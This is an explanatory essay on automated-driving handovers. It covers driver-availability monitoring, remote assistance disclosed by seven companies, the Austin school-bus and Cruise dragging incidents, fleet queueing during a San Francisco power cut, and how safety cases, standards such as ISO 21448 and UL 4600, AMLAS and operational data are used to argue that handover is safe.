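A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or has left the seat, so the UN rules require the car to monitor the driver. The car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it must warn the driver immediately, and it must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

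These limits can add up. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign of availability, the car could take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 seconds and then wait at least ten more before it begins to stop. That makes 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so this is safe only if it meets nothing it can't handle.

Being available also requires much less of a driver than being attentive. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so they can pass the availability test. The car checks where the driver is looking only when the driver tries to take over. Even then, a driver who is looking at the road may not have noticed a fast car in the next lane.

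Researchers are trying to measure the driver's mental state more directly. Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, combine a cabin camera with heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high. When the classification is uncertain, the system can defer by withholding the label and triggering a safety response, such as a warning. This reduced the share of high-demand states wrongly labelled as low from 17.37% to about 5%.

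The improvement comes partly from not answering, so it has to be weighed against the extra warnings. The labels were also based on the driving scenario rather than on a test of whether the person could take over. Qiu and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one set of data could become unreliable for groups that differed from it. A driver monitor can therefore be overconfident about an unusual driver, just as a sign classifier can be about an unusual sign.

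## Asking a remote human, and stopping while the car waits

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it sends its questions over a mobile network to an assistant in an office. Narrow questions are practical because the assistant only has to answer them, not drive. The same person can tell one car that a lane is closed and help a car in another city a few seconds later. But the assistant sees only what the car sends, and the car has to do something while it waits.

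### How the exchange works

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Markey's office published their replies in one collection, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a developer of self-driving trucks. The details differ between companies, but an exchange usually takes five steps:

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It keeps driving if it can, and otherwise slows down or stops.
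2. It sends a request with views from the car's cameras and either a question or a proposed plan. Waymo's system passes each request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a different path.
4. The ADS checks the advice against what its sensors show at that moment, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
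5. The assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, usually from another car.

Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene. It also says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant replies. For example, a car might ask how to get past a delivery van, and the van might drive off before the assistant replies.

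As with takeover requests, a wait of a few seconds is too long for most questions about a single sign, so remote assistance works best for a car that has already slowed down. Motional, a robotaxi company, says its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's exchanges concerned unusual static obstacles. Its cars have since become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. Motional hasn't published the total number of exchanges, so these percentages don't show whether its cars request help less often overall.

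### What seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the letters and some follow-up answers. The table combines the report's findings with the letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Remote control of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
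| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | None |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | None |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms for US sites, 250 ms abroad | 2 mph, to move a stopped car onto a shoulder |
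| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | None |

As of February 2026, Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's operators can take over only when the car is nearly or fully stopped and other remedies have failed.

Six of the companies require their remote assistants to hold a US driver's licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few who can't get one because of a physical disability. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold local licences. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, because road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these assistants on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States.

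Markey's office also treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns people who steer from a distance, so it applies more to Tesla's direct control than to an assistant who answers yes or no. At 35 mph, a car travels 1.6 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, and 78 metres if the assistant takes five seconds to study the scene. Outdated images are a greater danger for this kind of advice, because the assistant may correctly describe a scene that has already changed.

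Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Those figures date from February, and Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes covered 4,488 vehicles. The ratio doesn't show how much the cars depend on people, because none of the seven companies disclosed how often their cars request help.

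The staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how often the cars can ask for help. Waymo's cars drive a combined 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. In that hour, 70 assistants have 252,000 seconds of working time in total, or about 10.6 seconds per mile. If each request took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, the cars could ask at most once every 2.8 miles on average. The true rate may be far lower, since the assistants have other duties and must have some time to spare.

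Waymo calls its request rate a trade secret and says the raw number isn't material because so many requests need no answer. That is a fair objection, and it would be more useful to know how often an answer changes what the car does and how often such an answer is wrong. The second figure is the human error rate h in the threshold formula. Waymo probably has an estimate of it, because it scores assistants on correctness and handling time and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake.

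An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit covered training, procedures and whether the work counts as assistance rather than driving. Waymo's description of the audit includes no error rate.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier between opposing traffic. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

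According to the NTSB, an empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past on the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none crashed.

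The ADS acted correctly at first, but the human's answer led it to break the law. Deferral is normally meant to let a person correct the software's mistakes, but here it introduced one. If nobody had answered the question and the car had waited for the bus to leave, it would have been delayed by perhaps a minute.

The NTSB describes its findings as preliminary and has not explained why the assistant said no. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. The assistant worked at one of Waymo's US sites, so we can learn little from the case about overseas staff. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds seems an unlikely cause, because the Waymo car had been standing long enough for several other cars to pass. The connection would have to have been much slower than usual to explain the assistant's answer.

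The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so "No" could answer either part. A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing instead of keeping it waiting until the bus leaves. A developer could split the question in two, or require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows the car to pass.

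#### An earlier defect with a different cause

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because cars were passing school buses, but the fault it described did not involve a remote assistant. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explains that its automated driving system (ADS) is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

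Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. It reported no collisions.

The mistake was in ranking two rules, and a confidence threshold can't catch that kind of mistake. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the software detected any uncertainty that could have triggered a question to a remote human. In the January case, the car stopped, detected uncertainty and sent a question.

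An incident in Atlanta may have had another cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That could explain why the car set off, but it is a weaker explanation for why the car then drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm.

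#### Incidents after the fix

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when students were boarding or leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

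The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. "After that, they had another two or three violations," a district official said in an article on file with the Oregon Legislature. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, up from 19 before the recall.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is still not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found Waymo at fault.

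Incidents could have become rarer after the fix even though most of them happened then, because that period was much longer. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, so the cars ran it for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Incidents did continue after the fix, either because the original fault survived or because there were other faults, such as a wrong answer from an assistant.

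Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a record of the violation. Cameras on Austin's buses record violations automatically, while reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to see the car.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, is one of Waymo's sharpest critics. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the query, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks what evidence should force a company to stop driving at certain times. A human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. Koopman argues that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used the tracking apps that show where school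 buses are.

Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at school-bus violations, while Waymo has claimed to be better than humans. Koopman calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't show the calculation. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered. Human violations are also common. For example, five other drivers passed the same bus in January.

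### Can a car reject the answer it asked for?

All seven companies told Markey their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' claim is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others.

A car can check a remote assistant's suggested path relatively easily because its sensors can measure whether the way is clear. If the path runs through a parked truck, the car can detect the truck. Waymo describes a car that needed help finding a way around an obstacle but delayed taking the assistant's route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

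An answer about what something means is much harder to check. In Austin, a collision check would probably have allowed the car to drive on, because the lane beside the bus was open. The main reason to stay stopped was the legal meaning of the bus's signals, which was what the car had asked about. Zoox says that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the car can detect a conflict only if it already has reliable information about the relevant facts.

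In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. Waymo told a Senate hearing that such information is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that the same is true of an accelerator pedal. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) defends the partnership between people and cars as something the industry should discuss openly. Whether assistants count as drivers matters for licensing and liability, but for safety it is more useful to ask how much weight the software gives their answers.

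#### Treating the answer as evidence

A car could reject a wrong answer if it combined the answer with its own estimate. Let q be the car's probability that the signals are active before it asks, and h the share of such questions that assistants get wrong in either direction. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P = \frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)(1-h)}$$

The table gives P for two assumed error rates:

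| Car's estimate before asking | After "No", if h = 2% | After "No", if h = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| 98% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

If assistants are wrong 2% of the time, a "No" leaves the car's estimated probability that the signals are active above 50% only if it was above 98% before the car asked. A car with an estimate that high would seldom need to ask, but Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could proceed confidently. In those cases, the car could plausibly reject the assistant's answer.

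But the car should sometimes keep waiting even when the answer is probably right. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting. The car should then pass only if P is below 1%. With a 2% error rate, a car that had put the chance of active signals at 60% should keep waiting after a "No", because a 3% chance of driving past children is still too high. It should pass after a "No" only if its own estimate was below about 33%.

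The car should also give the assistant's answer less weight when both rely on the same images. If glare hides the lights from the camera, both may miss them. Waiting can help because the car collects new images, which it can send to a second assistant. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer, so it is unclear whether the Austin car weighed the reply at all or simply followed it.

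### When one cause makes many cars ask

Drivers in the seat each answer for one car, but remote assistants serve a whole fleet. That is efficient as long as the requests come at different times. The following example uses Waymo's figures of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants. Everything else in it is an assumption:

- All the cars are driving, and each asks for help after 30 minutes on the move.
- Each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time.
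- Any assistant can answer any request, in the order in which they arrive.

The fleet then makes about 100 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 140. If requests arrive at random, the chance of having to wait for a free assistant is about one in 200, according to a standard queueing formula.

Now suppose that a power cut switches off the traffic lights in a city with 800 of the cars. Assume that each of these cars reaches a dark junction after one minute of driving and asks for help at every one. With answers in 30 seconds, they would make more than 500 requests a minute, far more than the assistants can handle. A queue forms. Cars that are waiting don't ask anything new, so the queue stops growing when the fleet makes requests only as fast as the assistants answer them. If W is the time in minutes from question to answer, this happens when

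$$\frac{2200}{30+W} + \frac{800}{1+W} = 140$$

The calculated wait for an answer is about 8.6 minutes. The affected cars spend nine-tenths of their time standing still, so about 720 of them are waiting at junctions at any moment. A car in another city where the traffic lights work waits just as long, because it shares the same remote assistants.

Bringing the wait back to 30 seconds would take about 300 assistants. But if the cars treated dark lights as an all-way stop and asked at only one junction in ten, the original 70 assistants would keep the wait to about 1.4 minutes. A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis.

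A long queue also changes when the car should ask. In the earlier example, a wrong label had a penalty of 100 and a question had a penalty of 1, so with a perfect human the car should ask whenever its confidence was below 0.99. If the penalty of 1 reflects a 30-second wait and grows in proportion to the wait, a question that takes 8.6 minutes has a penalty of about 17, and the threshold falls to 0.83. Few developers would want a car to cross a junction with a 17% chance of being wrong, so they need to decide in advance how it should handle a predictable event like a power cut.

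#### The San Francisco power cut

When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers long enough to add to the congestion.

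This is the same mechanism as in the example. Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully in one day, so the real cars evidently asked less often than the imaginary ones. The company's explanation didn't include the number of requests or the length of the waits, so we can't use it to check the example's figures. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

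The checks were probably sensible for each car on its own. Their drawback appeared only when hundreds of cars used them at once, which is hard to find by testing one car at a time.

### What a stop can cost

If no answer comes, the companies rely on the car to stop safely. Aurora says its trucks would pull off the freeway, and Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place without the help it requested.

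A stopped car can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. *When Stopping Fails* collects public reports of such cases:

- After a shooting in Austin in 2026 that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew until a first responder steered it away.
- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not move.
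- San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 of repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.
- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

These cases come from news reports, court papers and officials' complaints, so they can't show how often such stops happen. The survey also doesn't establish whether any patient was worse off because of a delay. But the cases do show a problem that crash statistics leave out. The car that blocked the ambulance crew hit nobody, and it may well have reached a minimal risk condition under the SAE definition.

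The harm a stop can do therefore depends on where the car is. Waiting behind a school bus does almost no harm, but waiting in front of an ambulance could lead to a death, so a fixed value for D, the cost of asking, can't represent both. To set a higher D at an emergency scene, the car would have to recognise the scene, and its perception is least reliable in unusual situations like that. First responders can try to reach a remote assistant or move the car by hand, but both take time.

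#### Moving after a collision

The best-known case of a harmful fallback involved a car that had already stopped. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. *When Stopping Fails* notes that the dragging was not fully disclosed at first.

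Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over when it should have stayed still. Clearing the lane is usually the better choice, and the Stanford essay on the minimal risk condition would require it in most cases. Here, pulling over caused serious further injury. The software didn't treat its classification of the crash as uncertain, so it didn't wait for a human before moving.

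By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The car blocked a lane in the meantime, but that mattered less than having a person look at the scene first.

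That order of events may not be guaranteed. Waymo told Markey that it designs its ADS to pull over after detecting a collision, "with or without" confirmation from an assistant. This protects passengers in a busy lane if the connection fails. But the car may then have to check by itself that nobody is underneath it, and the letter doesn't explain how.

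## How developers argue that the handover is safe

Before a company lets a car hand decisions to people, it has to show that the car, the human and the fallback work together. It usually does this with a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results or analysis.

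For a handover, the broad claim breaks into three:

- The car asks for help whenever acting on its own label would be too risky.
- The human answers correctly, and early enough for the answer to matter.
- If the car gets no usable answer, it behaves safely without one.

A strong claim in the safety argument can make up for a weak one. For example, human assistants can respond slowly if the car can wait safely almost anywhere, but they need to respond quickly if it is on a motorway.

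### A safety case for one sign

In this example, the hazard is that a car reads an unseen sign as a higher speed limit and drives at that speed. The rates below are invented, but the missed-alarm rate is close to what Masana and colleagues measured for unseen signs that are very similar to signs in the training data.

| Step | Assumed rate | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets an unseen sign that lowers the limit | Once in 100 hours | Fleet recordings and official sign lists |
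| The classifier confidently reads it as a higher limit | 20% | Tests with whole sign classes left out of training |
| The out-of-distribution detector raises no alarm | 20% | The same tests, with look-alike signs |
| The human doesn't correct the mistake in time | 10% | Road trials or reviewed requests |

Multiplying the four rates gives

$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.00004 \text{ per hour}$$

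or once in 25,000 hours. This calculation suits a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to watch the signs whether or not an alarm sounds. At Level 3 or 4, the human learns of the problem only from the alarm. A missed alarm is then enough to cause the hazard, and the human's 10% error rate applies only to the signs that the detector flags:

$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.00056 \text{ per hour}$$

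That is once in about 1,800 hours, 14 times as often. A perfect human would improve it to once in 2,500 hours. Halving the missed alarms would do slightly more, at once in about 2,600. (The calculation leaves out signs that the classifier reads with low confidence. The car asks about those too, and the human can get them wrong.)

#### Shared causes

Both results assume that the failures are independent, which is unlikely. An unseen sign that looks very much like an 80 sign can mislead the classifier and also seem familiar to the detector. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how much this matters. If two components each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

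$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, this is 13.6% instead of 4%, and the hazard in the Level 2 car occurs once in about 7,400 hours. The driver may also fail on the same signs, because a design rare enough to be missing from the training data may be new to the driver too. If drivers fail on 30% of these signs instead of 10%, the hazard occurs once in about 2,450 hours, roughly a tenth of the interval originally estimated.

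The relative error from assuming independence grows as the components get better. Two independent components that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. If their failures had a correlation of only 0.01, they would fail together about once in 91,000 cases.

The value of 0.6 comes from their experiments, in which pairs of networks classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation between the networks' failures ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate images lowered it the most, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. These tasks are simple, and the failures of a camera and a lidar may be less correlated. But the researchers also calculate that proving that a correlation is close enough to zero takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A developer who multiplies failure rates therefore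 also needs evidence that the failures are independent, and may not be able to collect enough.

### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a memory fault that leaves an old speed limit on the screen. As Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, the developer rates each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Based on these ratings, the hazard is assigned either a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development, or "quality management", which adds no special safety requirements.

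A life-threatening hazard in a very common situation gets level B if a driver can easily control it and level D if a driver can hardly control it. Changing a car from Level 2 to Level 3 can therefore raise the requirements for an unchanged sign reader, because the driver is no longer watching the road.

An unseen sign involves no malfunction, since the camera and the software work exactly as the developer built them. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

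| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A familiar sign in clear weather | A faded sign that the developer knows the classifier misreads |
| **Unknown** | A new sign that the car happens to handle well | A new sign that the car confidently misreads |

The developer looks for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, then changes the design or restricts where the car can drive. The developer then tests the known unsafe scenarios to check whether the changes worked, and searches more widely for unknown ones. The standard also requires monitoring after release, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes.

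Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and the two standards led to different results. Switching the feature on by mistake needed no safety level under ISO 26262, because the driver remained responsible, but it required further work under ISO 21448, because the perception software could wrongly judge a road suitable and someone could be severely injured.

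Henne, Gansloser and colleagues argue in an undated white paper, *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, that calibrated confidence and out-of-distribution detection shrink the unknown unsafe area. These methods can do so only if the alarms they raise lead to a safe response. When a human assistant answers the resulting question wrongly, as in Austin, the scenario stays unsafe.

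Neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of that gap with guidance on machine learning, including robustness testing and redundancy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. The paper says this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems. In the sign example, ISO/PAS 8800 would help a developer show that the classifier meets the 20% limit, but not work out whether 20% is low enough.

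UL 4600 concerns the safety case itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes UL 4600 as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous systems. It is therefore the most natural framework for combining the arguments about the classifier, the human and the fallback.

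### AMLAS and a complete published example

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the machine-learning part of a safety case. Its six stages would apply to a sign reader roughly as follows:

1. **Scope.** The developer takes the safety requirements for the whole car and decides which of them the sign reader must meet.
2. **Requirements.** These become measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of confident errors on unseen signs.
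3. **Data.** The developer specifies and collects images for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** The developer trains the classifier and records the choices made along the way.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the classifier on images that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** The developer installs it in the car and tests the whole system.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and a problem at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one.

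Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the machine-learning component. They tell developers to consider any human who provides oversight or fallback, and to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But they take the car-level requirements as correct. If those requirements are based on drivers catching 90% of mistakes, a developer could apply AMLAS flawlessly and still base the safety argument on a wrong number.

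It is also difficult to turn a requirement for the whole car into a target for single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through an example with software that helps aircraft avoid areas marked with no-entry signs. The software confirms a sign only after a set number of detections within a fixed run of images, so the relevant accuracy is that of the whole run.

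#### SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case, along with the software and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a simulated emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. It works only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case required 34 documents and data sets, even for this very simple system.

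The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. To prevent needless braking, SMIRK rejects detections that look unlike its training data. The table shows the results on images set aside for verification.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the unfamiliarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

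SMIRK exceeded the limit on false detections without the check. With the check, it met both limits but missed about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. An unfamiliar image stops the car from braking in SMIRK, whereas in a sign reader it would prompt a question to a human. In both cases, the safety case must account for the check's drawbacks.

In the published counts, of the 2,762 pedestrians that SMIRK missed only because of the check, 2,546 were adult men, and all were within 50 metres. If men and women appear equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed about 8% of the men there. SMIRK still meets the 7% limit because the limit applies to all pedestrians together, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. But these counts make it doubtful that SMIRK meets their requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance.

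In the driving tests, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 basic scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the other objects, but those were simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The case shows that developers can use AMLAS to produce an argument that outsiders can check in detail. The case doesn't test a handover, because the driver appears only in the hazard ratings, as someone who could brake if SMIRK didn't.

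### Updating the argument from live data

A safety case written before release depends on estimates, such as one dangerous unseen sign per 100 hours. Data from the road can show whether those estimates were right. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, link claims in a safety case to measurements taken during operation. Confidence in a claim rises slowly while the measurements stay within their limits and drops promptly when one falls outside them. They demonstrate this in simulation with a detector for construction cones. The update rule deliberately departs from exact probability theory to respond faster to danger.

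*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes a Bayesian network that uses live evidence to assign a sign-recognition system one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". An unfamiliar sign can trigger the worst state, in which the car falls back to a limited form of cruise control. The researchers tested the network in a simulated line of vehicles following a human driver. The network doesn't by itself correct the estimates in the written safety case.

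Long-term updating is the aim of Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*. Their method divides driving into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate record for each. With r successes and s failures, and no prior leaning either way, the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

If the car isn't sure which situation it is in, it splits the result. At 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the rainy record and 0.2 to the dry one. The table shows how this worked for a detector of people in labelled street images:

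| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall rate can't be used to judge the rate in fog, even though it looks precise because it includes almost 25,000 people. The fog estimate is very rough because it comes from only 22 people, some of whom may appear in the same image. It is still a good reason for a developer to keep the car out of fog until there is more data.

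The hardest part of live updating is knowing when the car was wrong. Herd and colleagues used images that people had already labelled. Signs on the road have no such labels, so a car that confidently reads a 50 sign as 80 records the error as a normal reading. To find these errors, the fleet would need an independent check, such as a map, readings from other cars, or people who review a random sample of signs.

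Salako and Muhammad point out that when a safety monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. Similarly, if a car slows down, asks a human about a sign and continues safely, that doesn't show whether the request was necessary. Someone has to use recordings to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also show that when logs record only "failure", without separating missed alarms from false ones, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

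### Estimating hazards that nobody has listed

A developer can only write a safety argument about a hazard that someone has thought of. Three sources of evidence help to estimate how many hazards remain unidentified.

**Road miles.** Driving exposes the car to real conditions, including ones nobody predicted, but serious crashes are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues start from a rate of one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads in 2019. By the usual zero-error bound, a fleet would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Showing that it is ten times safer would take 7.5 billion kilometres. Testing the perception software alone to this standard would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion.

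A simulator can produce dangerous scenes far faster than a fleet can find them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to create layouts with features such as hidden objects and narrow passages. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of them, the framework flags it as an unknown unsafe scenario, and developers can then fix the cause. This gives developers a list of failures but doesn't show how often they would happen on real roads. A simulator also contains only what has been put into it, so a sign design that neither the engineers nor the AI has produced will never appear. Borg and colleagues found that this restriction severely limited the variety of objects they could use to test false detections.

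**The rate of new surprises.** Suppose a company sorts 10,000 requests for help by cause, and 40 causes have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, puts the probability that the next request has a completely new cause at

$$\frac{\text{causes seen once}}{\text{all requests}} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

or one new cause in every 250 requests. If this rate keeps falling, the fleet has probably met most of the common problems in its area. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it no longer holds when the company enters a new city. It also gives no indication of how dangerous the next surprise will be.

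The greatest weakness of counting new causes of handover requests is that the count includes only surprises that somebody noticed. Confident misreadings don't trigger requests, so a fleet could have very few new causes and still misread the same sign every day because it was missing from the training data. Counting the mistakes found in a random sample of ordinary drives would help, but reviewers would need to check many drives to find a rare mistake.

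### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

All these estimates describe the software the cars were running at the time. After an update, a company could count all its earlier miles, which assumes that nothing got worse, or discard them all, which wastes useful evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving the old evidence partial weight.

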